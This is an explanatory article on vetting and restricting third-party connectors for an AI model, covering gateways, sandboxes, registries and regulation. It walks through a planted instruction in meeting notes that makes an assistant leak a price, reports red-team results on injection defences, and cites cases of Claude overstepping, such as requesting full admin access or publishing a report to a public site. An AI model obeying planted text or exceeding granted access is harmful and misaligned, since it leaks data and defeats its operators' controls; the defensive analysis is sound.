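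If the gateway refuses no calls for a month, it may be that nobody tried anything forbidden, or that the gateway has stopped checking. The company can find out by sending a forbidden call itself every week and seeing whether the gateway refuses it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, lists two more of their principles that apply to permits. The system should refuse any access that nobody has explicitly permitted, and it should check every access to every object.

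Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because an agent chooses its own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, leaves open how to apply it when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. Agents may also request too much access. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

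A component with minimal access can still use it on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To record usage statistics, the compiler had permission to write to its own folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

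The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify to the operating system which it was using. Hardy notes that the code for writing the output was correct until someone gave the compiler access to the folder.

The hypothetical assistant is a confused deputy when it obeys an instruction in a meeting note. It can search notes and read mail because the employee is allowed to. When a line written by a guest in a note leads the assistant to look up a price, the company's systems receive a valid request from an authorised account. Access rules alone can't detect the problem, because the request is authorised even though it serves the guest's purpose.

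Hardy's solution was to replace file names with unforgeable tickets, each of which both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would hand over a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file couldn't direct anything there. (Computer scientists call such a ticket a capability, which is a different sense of the word from everything a component could do.)

For the assistant, the equivalent might be a token that is valid only for Tuesday's meeting with one supplier. But a model that holds several tokens may still use the wrong one, because it can't reliably tell the employee's words from the guest's. Software outside the model would have to issue the tokens based only on the employee's request.

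### Allowlists, scopes and short-lived credentials

An allowlist, or list of approved components, stops an employee from attaching a connector just by pasting in an address, but it doesn't limit what a listed connector does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing approved versions as well as tools.

An allowlist entry can also permit far more than its author realised. Some users of Claude Code, for example, let it run any Python program without asking. The entry names one tool, but Python programs can delete files or send them anywhere.

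MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise access. OAuth tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read notes". If the assistant tries to post a comment with a read-only token, the notes service will reject the call. However, the service decides how narrow its scopes are, and one that permits reading usually covers every note in the account.

The invented connector's scope limits the assistant but not the notes firm, because the firm runs the service that checks the token. If a connector needed the company's mail, its scope could also limit its publisher, since the mail provider would check the token and could refuse the publisher.

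With administrator consent, an employee who clicks "Accept" sends a request to an administrator, who must approve it before the service issues a token. This prevents employees from hastily granting access to company accounts, but it doesn't cover private accounts or pasted keys, which also don't appear in the company's sign-in records.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token is useful. The attacker in October's Cursor breach found working credentials in stored records of coding sessions. Credentials that lasted no more than an hour would probably have expired before the attacker found them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. These can still be misused during the job. An application that renews its tokens automatically also usually keeps a longer-lived secret to do so, which the company must protect too.

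### Gateways, sandboxes and outbound limits

A gateway is a program that sits between the host system and its components and checks each call against the permit. Checking only once is risky. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access at startup and then relies on saved decisions. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use functions for managing customers' accounts, because nothing checks later requests.

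A gateway can refuse a forbidden tool, an unauthorised user or an expired permit. It can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as the one about mail in the connector's permit. But it can't check calls that don't pass through it. If the assistant runs in its vendor's cloud, the vendor has to route the calls through the gateway or offer equivalent checks. A gateway that holds tokens for many services is also an attractive target for attackers.

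Local servers and scripts need a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox is meant to provide what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, in which a borrowed program can use data but can't release it. In practice, some outside addresses must stay reachable. Anthropic describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A network rule that allowed that site because developers needed it would not have blocked this.

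Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure each new ability, and that anything needing access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox on the company's side can't confine a remote connector's program.

### One call allowed, one refused

Suppose the invented company has a gateway, and the assistant's access to mail also passes through it. The employee opens a new session and asks what the company promised the supplier on Tuesday. The model writes a call to the search tool with the supplier's name and the date.

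1. The gateway finds the connector on the allowlist and confirms that its permit hasn't expired.
2. It compares the hash of the current tool definitions with the one from 9 November. They match.
3. It confirms that the call is to the search tool, that the employee is in the sales team, and that the session hasn't opened mail or files.
4. It adds a one-hour, read-only token, forwards the call and logs it.
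5. The notes service accepts the token and returns part of a transcript.

Suppose an attacker controls the notes firm's server and has added a line to the transcript instructing the assistant to find the company's maximum price in recent mail and then search the notes for that figure. To comply, the model opens the mail with access it already has and writes a second search call that contains the price.

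The tool, user, token and hash are the same as before, so most of the checks pass. The gateway refuses the call only because the session has now opened mail, so the price never reaches the attacker. Without that condition, the gateway would have allowed the call and logged it as an ordinary search by an authorised employee.

The permit doesn't prevent every harm from the altered transcript. The attacker could have changed the record of what the supplier said on Tuesday, and the assistant would have passed the error on to the employee.

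After an incident like this, an engineer would revoke the permit by removing the connector from the list, cancelling its tokens and ending open sessions. The sessions have to end because the attacker's text may still be in the model's input. Revocation can't recover search terms that the firm has already received. The company should practise revoking a permit once while nothing is wrong, because a token that still works afterwards would show that someone had issued it outside the gateway.

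### What administrators can set in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic gives administrators of Claude Code a file of managed settings. Until recently, Claude Code normally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier model permits or blocks actions in place of the user. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in.

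An administrator can set one mode as the default for the whole organisation, or turn auto mode off. The classifier also has "hard deny" rules for actions it should never approve, even when a user asks for them, and an organisation can add its own. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also describes lists of permitted and forbidden MCP servers, where the forbidden list takes precedence.

OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a similar requirements file that users can't override. Administrators can use it to limit which approval policies and sandbox modes people may choose, and to list the permitted MCP servers. Codex then enables a server only if both its name and its command or web address match the list.

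These controls cover much of a permit's component, scope and issuer, but they don't replace the comparison of tool definitions. Both products are coding agents, so a company would need to find the corresponding settings in its general assistant.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Many permits rely on a person to confirm individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

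An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

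The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with its classifier. But even if employees were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

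People are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The rejections suggest that users read the plans, though some are probably about quality rather than safety.

Confirmation is therefore a weak safeguard for routine calls, but probably a better one for rare actions with an obvious effect. An employee asked to approve a comment containing her company's maximum price has a fair chance of noticing the price, unless she has already approved fifty harmless comments that day. Refusing the comment tool altogether, as the hypothetical reviewer did, doesn't depend on her attention.

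### Tests of automated enforcement

Auto mode's classifier tries to check purpose as well as access by judging whether the user authorised an action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it.

Anthropic has published several tests of it, using different versions:

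| Test | Harmful actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions | 83% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 89% |
| Attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted into coding sessions | 88% before changes, 93% after |

The first row matters most for everyday use, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true share of such actions that the classifier misses could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" isn't permission to overwrite a project's history.

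In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the same version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that made 500 harmless calls would have about two blocked by mistake, and it can usually try another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.0% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review, so the review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The testers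 used their own browser tools instead of either company's, and OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

A classifier can make mistakes of judgement that a fixed rule can't. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that relies on fixed rules. One model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from the outside text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks every tool call against rules written in advance.

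On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The proof covers only what the rules cover, so someone has to write good rules, and CaMeL would not correct a false price it extracted from a document. The trade-off seems reasonable for a company with a few well-understood tasks, but it would be harder to justify for a general assistant, whose users constantly think of new requests.

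### Default refusal, delay and workarounds

The main argument for default refusal is that an employee will complain the same day if the company wrongly refuses a connector, but nobody may notice a wrongly allowed one until data has gone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would rule out an assistant that reads everyone's mail, and few companies that already have one are likely to give it up.

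Refusing a connector also pushes people towards workarounds. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or set the product to stop prompting them about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These figures concern frequent prompts rather than a refused connector, but the temptation is similar. An employee who can't attach the notes connector may copy transcripts into a private assistant account, where the company has no allowlist, gateway or log.

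An administrator can block some workarounds on company machines, but deciding permit requests quickly is a better remedy for most of the others. HSE advises sites to spread out permit requests or provide more people to authorise them at busy times, and a software team can do the same.

The order of reviews also affects how long employees wait. Suppose the invented company's reviewer has ten hours a week for reviews, and a full review of 16 hours arrives just before five light ones of half an hour each. If she takes them in order, five employees wait until the second week for decisions that need two and a half hours in total. Doing the light reviews first would give all five an answer within a couple of days and delay the full review by only two and a half hours of working time.

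While the full review is pending, she can issue a narrow temporary permit. The meeting-notes employee could use the search tool for two weeks in a separate assistant that can't open mail or files. That would be enough to answer her question about what the company promised the supplier, and even if a transcript were hostile, the assistant would have no mailbox to search. The permit should expire automatically, because temporary permissions that someone has to remember to cancel often become permanent.

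## Who is responsible for the review

A full review of the meeting-notes connector takes the invented company's engineer 16 hours. If the notes firm has 500 business customers and each does the same review, they will spend 8,000 hours in total, much of it reading the same tool descriptions and privacy policy.

Suppose 10 of the 16 hours go to questions that have the same answer for every customer, such as who the publisher is and what descriptions the model receives. The other 6 go to questions about the customer's own setup, such as what its assistant can read.

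every customer does everything = 500 × 16 = 8,000 hours

one party does the common part = 10 + 500 × 6 = 3,010 hours

With these invented numbers, sharing would cut the work by more than 60%, but each customer would still have six hours of work that only it could do.

### The case for each party

The publisher wrote the program and, for a remote connector, is usually the only party that can read its code. It can also fix a flaw once for all its customers. But a dishonest publisher will approve its own malware, and an honest one may rush the review to release sooner. Even a careful publisher doesn't know what else each customer's assistant can access.

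A platform is more independent. It can make a check a condition of entry, which a single customer rarely can, and it can withdraw a harmful component from its whole directory at once. Its main difficulty is volume. If a directory receives 500 skills a day, reviewing each for half an hour would take about 30 full-time reviewers. The platform also cannot review a connector that an employee adds by pasting in its address.

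The deploying organisation decides what its assistant can reach, and only it can test the assistant with everything connected. It also bears much of the loss from a leak, which gives it good reason to be careful. That incentive is incomplete, because the suppliers on the recorded calls could lose too and had no say in attaching the connector. The organisation also knows little about the component, and a firm of ten people may have nobody who could judge the code even if the publisher shared it.

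The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This principle works quite well for assigning individual checks, though it doesn't single out one party for the whole review. The publisher is best placed to look for flaws in its code, the platform to confirm who the publisher is, and the deploying organisation to test the component in its own host system. Checks will be missed if each party assumes that another has done them.

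### How the official MCP Registry passes the review on

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched its official registry as a preview in September 2025. The registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers that other directories can build on. It holds information that publishers report about their own servers, including each server's name, description and location, but not its code.

The registry does check who owns a name. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each server's name includes a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher must prove control of it. The invented notes firm could easily prove control of its domain, and a stranger could not list a server under it. However, a criminal who registered a domain one letter different from the firm's would pass the same check.

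The maintainers leave security scanning to package registries, such as npm, which host the code of local servers, and to the directories that copy entries from the official registry and offer them to users. The invented connector runs on its publisher's server and has no package, so package registries have nothing to scan. A directory could test the connector from outside, but each directory decides whether to do so.

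Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers that are merely buggy or have security vulnerabilities. A server that lets an attacker run commands on a user's machine could therefore stay listed as long as its author meant no harm and it worked.

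The user is the last reviewer in the chain. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaims responsibility for listed servers and "highly" recommends that users evaluate each one before deciding whether to use it. By then, several catalogues could list the invented connector without anyone but its publisher having called either of its tools.

The policy is defensible. The maintainers have little capacity for moderation and are open about it, and they intend AI applications to use directories that add their own checks rather than read the registry directly. A single gatekeeper for every public MCP server would also be slow, and its mistakes would affect everybody. But a company could mistake "official" for "approved". The maintainers seem to be aware of this danger, since the project's terms forbid people to use the registry's name in a way that implies endorsement.

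When the registry's maintainers mark an entry as deleted, its details usually remain available, and each directory decides whether to drop it. The project expects directories to fetch updates about once an hour. Neither marking nor dropping an entry uninstalls the component, so a company that builds its inventory partly from the registry should regularly check that inventory for components the registry now marks as deleted.

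A company can also run a private registry with the same interface, so applications that already support it can read the company's own list. The project recommends this for servers that outsiders can't reach, such as the order-lookup server at the invented company. A private registry would also be a convenient place to publish an allowlist, although the company would have to maintain the software itself.

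### What six cyber agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the most direct official advice on third-party components, in their guidance of May 2026. They recommend:

- checking, before including a component, that it comes from a trusted source and is up to date;
- keeping a trusted registry of third-party components;
- restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that these are secure;
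- consulting two US government documents on software bills of materials when buying agentic AI systems.

The agencies address this part of the guidance mainly to developers and vendors. Operators (here, deploying organisations) "may want to reference" it when choosing products. This makes sense for components a vendor builds into an agent, but the employee in the example attaches her connector after the company has bought the assistant, so the vendor never had a reason to check it. By letting employees extend the assistant, the company has taken on part of a developer's job, so it would do well to follow the developers' list.

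The agencies' advice for operators mostly covers how to deploy and run agents, such as widening their access in phases, isolating high-risk agents and monitoring what agents do, but a few recommendations concern responsibility. The agencies say operators should define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and assign responsibility for errors that the system causes. Operators or the system's designers, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The agencies also recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures, the parts of a system with far-reaching access.

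An appendix sets a stricter standard. Before introducing agents, organisations should use only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of", including effects outside the system. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every remote connector, because the owner can't read the connector's program. A more workable reading is that a named person must know what nobody has examined and accept that risk in writing. The invented company's review record does this with its "not examined" entry.

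The guidance also does not define "trusted source". A company could treat a connector's source as trusted because a directory lists the connector, while the directory relied on the official registry, which had checked only the name. Anyone who adopts the agencies' list should write down what a source must do to count as trusted.

The agencies describe the material as general, and none of it is binding. A regulator or court might still use it after an incident to judge whether a company took reasonable care, though it is hard to predict how much weight it would carry.

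### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST, the US standards institute, is working on more detailed guidance. It announced a programme for AI agents in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the planned output as "voluntary guidelines" that inform industry-led standards, so NIST won't license components or decide which ones a company may attach.

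The most advanced part concerns how organisations identify agents and authorise their actions. Booth and colleagues published their draft concept paper that same month and invited comments until 2 April. They limited the first effort to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. They left out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest case.

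The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. Under these principles, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it can't alter the record of its actions.

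Such a record would help an investigator after a leak, but it wouldn't show whether anybody had reviewed the connector. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but in mid-November its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments".

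NIST's control overlays are further behind. A control overlay is a set of security controls that NIST selects and adapts from its general catalogue for a particular kind of system, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. A company could use one as a checklist without working through the whole catalogue. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. By early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered only one outline for discussion, and it covers predictive AI. (The project got its new name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

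Private companies don't have to follow any of this unless a contract or another rule requires it. Federal agencies must already apply controls from NIST's general catalogue, so an overlay for agents could matter more to them once it exists.

The newest related guidance is for developers who train and evaluate frontier models, not for a company that wants to attach a connector. NIST and two other US agencies issued its ten voluntary practices in October for incidents in which agents override their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports.

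### European duties on suppliers

Article 25 of the EU AI Act creates binding duties, but only for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The provider of such a system is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Paragraph 4, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its obligations.

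The supplier therefore has to help with the provider's compliance, but the Article doesn't make it responsible for reviewing the finished system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think tank's analysis, describes AI supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. For example, an employee may attach a connector months after the purchase. The provider didn't choose the connector and may not know it exists, so it probably has no agreement with the connector's publisher.

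Under Article 25, a deploying organisation becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. If the invented company began using its assistant to rank job applicants from recorded interviews, it would probably become the provider and need a written agreement with the notes firm. It is less clear whether attaching one connector to an existing high-risk system would be a substantial modification.

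Paragraph 4 exempts third parties that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The exemption is reasonable, because a volunteer who gives away an MCP server can't negotiate with everyone who downloads it. But the provider's obligations stay the same, so it has to find out for itself what a cooperative supplier would have told it, which it can do partly by reading the code.

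The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on publishers whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers software supplied commercially on the EU market, including a local MCP server that a company sells. The publisher must assess the security risks, release the software without known exploitable flaws and draw up a software bill of materials. It must also fix flaws during a support period, normally at least five years. The publisher must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and must also inform affected users.

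For most products, the law requires the publisher to carry out the assessment itself. This is the first of the three answers and has the same weakness, although possible fines give publishers a reason to be honest. Publishers of malware will ignore the law. These duties mostly don't apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Another gap is that the Act generally doesn't cover standalone web services. It covers a publisher's server when a product needs that server to perform one of its functions, such as when a desktop recording program stores its transcripts there. Whether the Act covers the invented connector could therefore depend on whether the notes firm also supplies a program that relies on the same server.

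The two laws take effect in stages. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act are those in the law as adopted.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
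| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties of publishers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

A company that attaches a component in December 2026 can therefore expect a covered publisher to report attacks, but it can't yet rely on either law to ensure that the publisher built the component securely.

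### Who should have checked what after a leak

Suppose the invented company had skipped its review and left both of the connector's tools on. In January, the supplier's negotiator quotes the company's maximum price back to it. The logs contain a line that a guest typed into a meeting chat, followed by a search of the employee's mail and a comment containing the price.

The notes firm could say that its program worked as designed. It stored what the guest typed, returned it in a search and posted the comment the assistant wrote. The firm could have marked guests' words as coming from outsiders, which might have helped, but it could not have known that this customer's assistant could read mail.

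No directory had listed the connector, so no platform had reviewed it. Even if a platform had reviewed it, the functional test would probably have used harmless sample notes and no mailbox. But the assistant's vendor let the employee paste in the connector's address and click past a warning. One can reasonably argue that a business product should block unlisted connectors until an administrator allows them.

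That leaves the company, the only party that knew the assistant would have access to guests' words, private mail and a place to post all at once. It could also have found the problem with little testing. If the assistant obeys a planted instruction in 15% of runs, as it did in the company's test in the main version of this example, it has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.96).

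A leak with another cause would point to a different party:

| Invented cause of the leak | Check that could have prevented it | Best placed to do it | What the company could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest's instruction leads the assistant to post a price | Injection test with mail attached | Deploying organisation | Refused the comment tool |
| An intruder copies old searches from the notes firm's server | Security audit of the server; prompt deletion | Publisher | Asked for an audit report; limited what the assistant sends |
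| The employee installs an imitation from a directory | Check of the publisher's identity | Platform | Compared the domain with the real firm's |
| The publisher widens the search tool's description after approval | Comparison of tool definitions before each use | Platform that runs the assistant | Compared the saved hash itself |

The last column has an entry in every row, which is the best argument for giving the deploying organisation the final decision. It can't do all the checks well, but it can find out which ones someone has done and restrict the connector where a check is missing. A review record could have a column for who did each check and the evidence for it. A directory listing would then count as evidence only for what that directory examines.

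The party best placed to do a check isn't necessarily the one liable when it fails. If the invented leak exposed recordings of identifiable people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation would probably matter more than either of the newer laws. Under that regulation, a company that decides why and how to use personal data may engage only processors (outside firms that handle the data for it) that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and it needs a contract with each. It normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority. The invented company couldn't meet these duties by pointing out that the notes firm was listed in a directory.

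A contract can also cover what the laws leave out. The company could ask the notes firm to announce changes to its tools in advance, delete searches after 30 days and report break-ins within a day. A large customer may well get these terms, but a small one will more likely have to accept the firm's standard conditions. In practice, it can then only limit how much data it sends.
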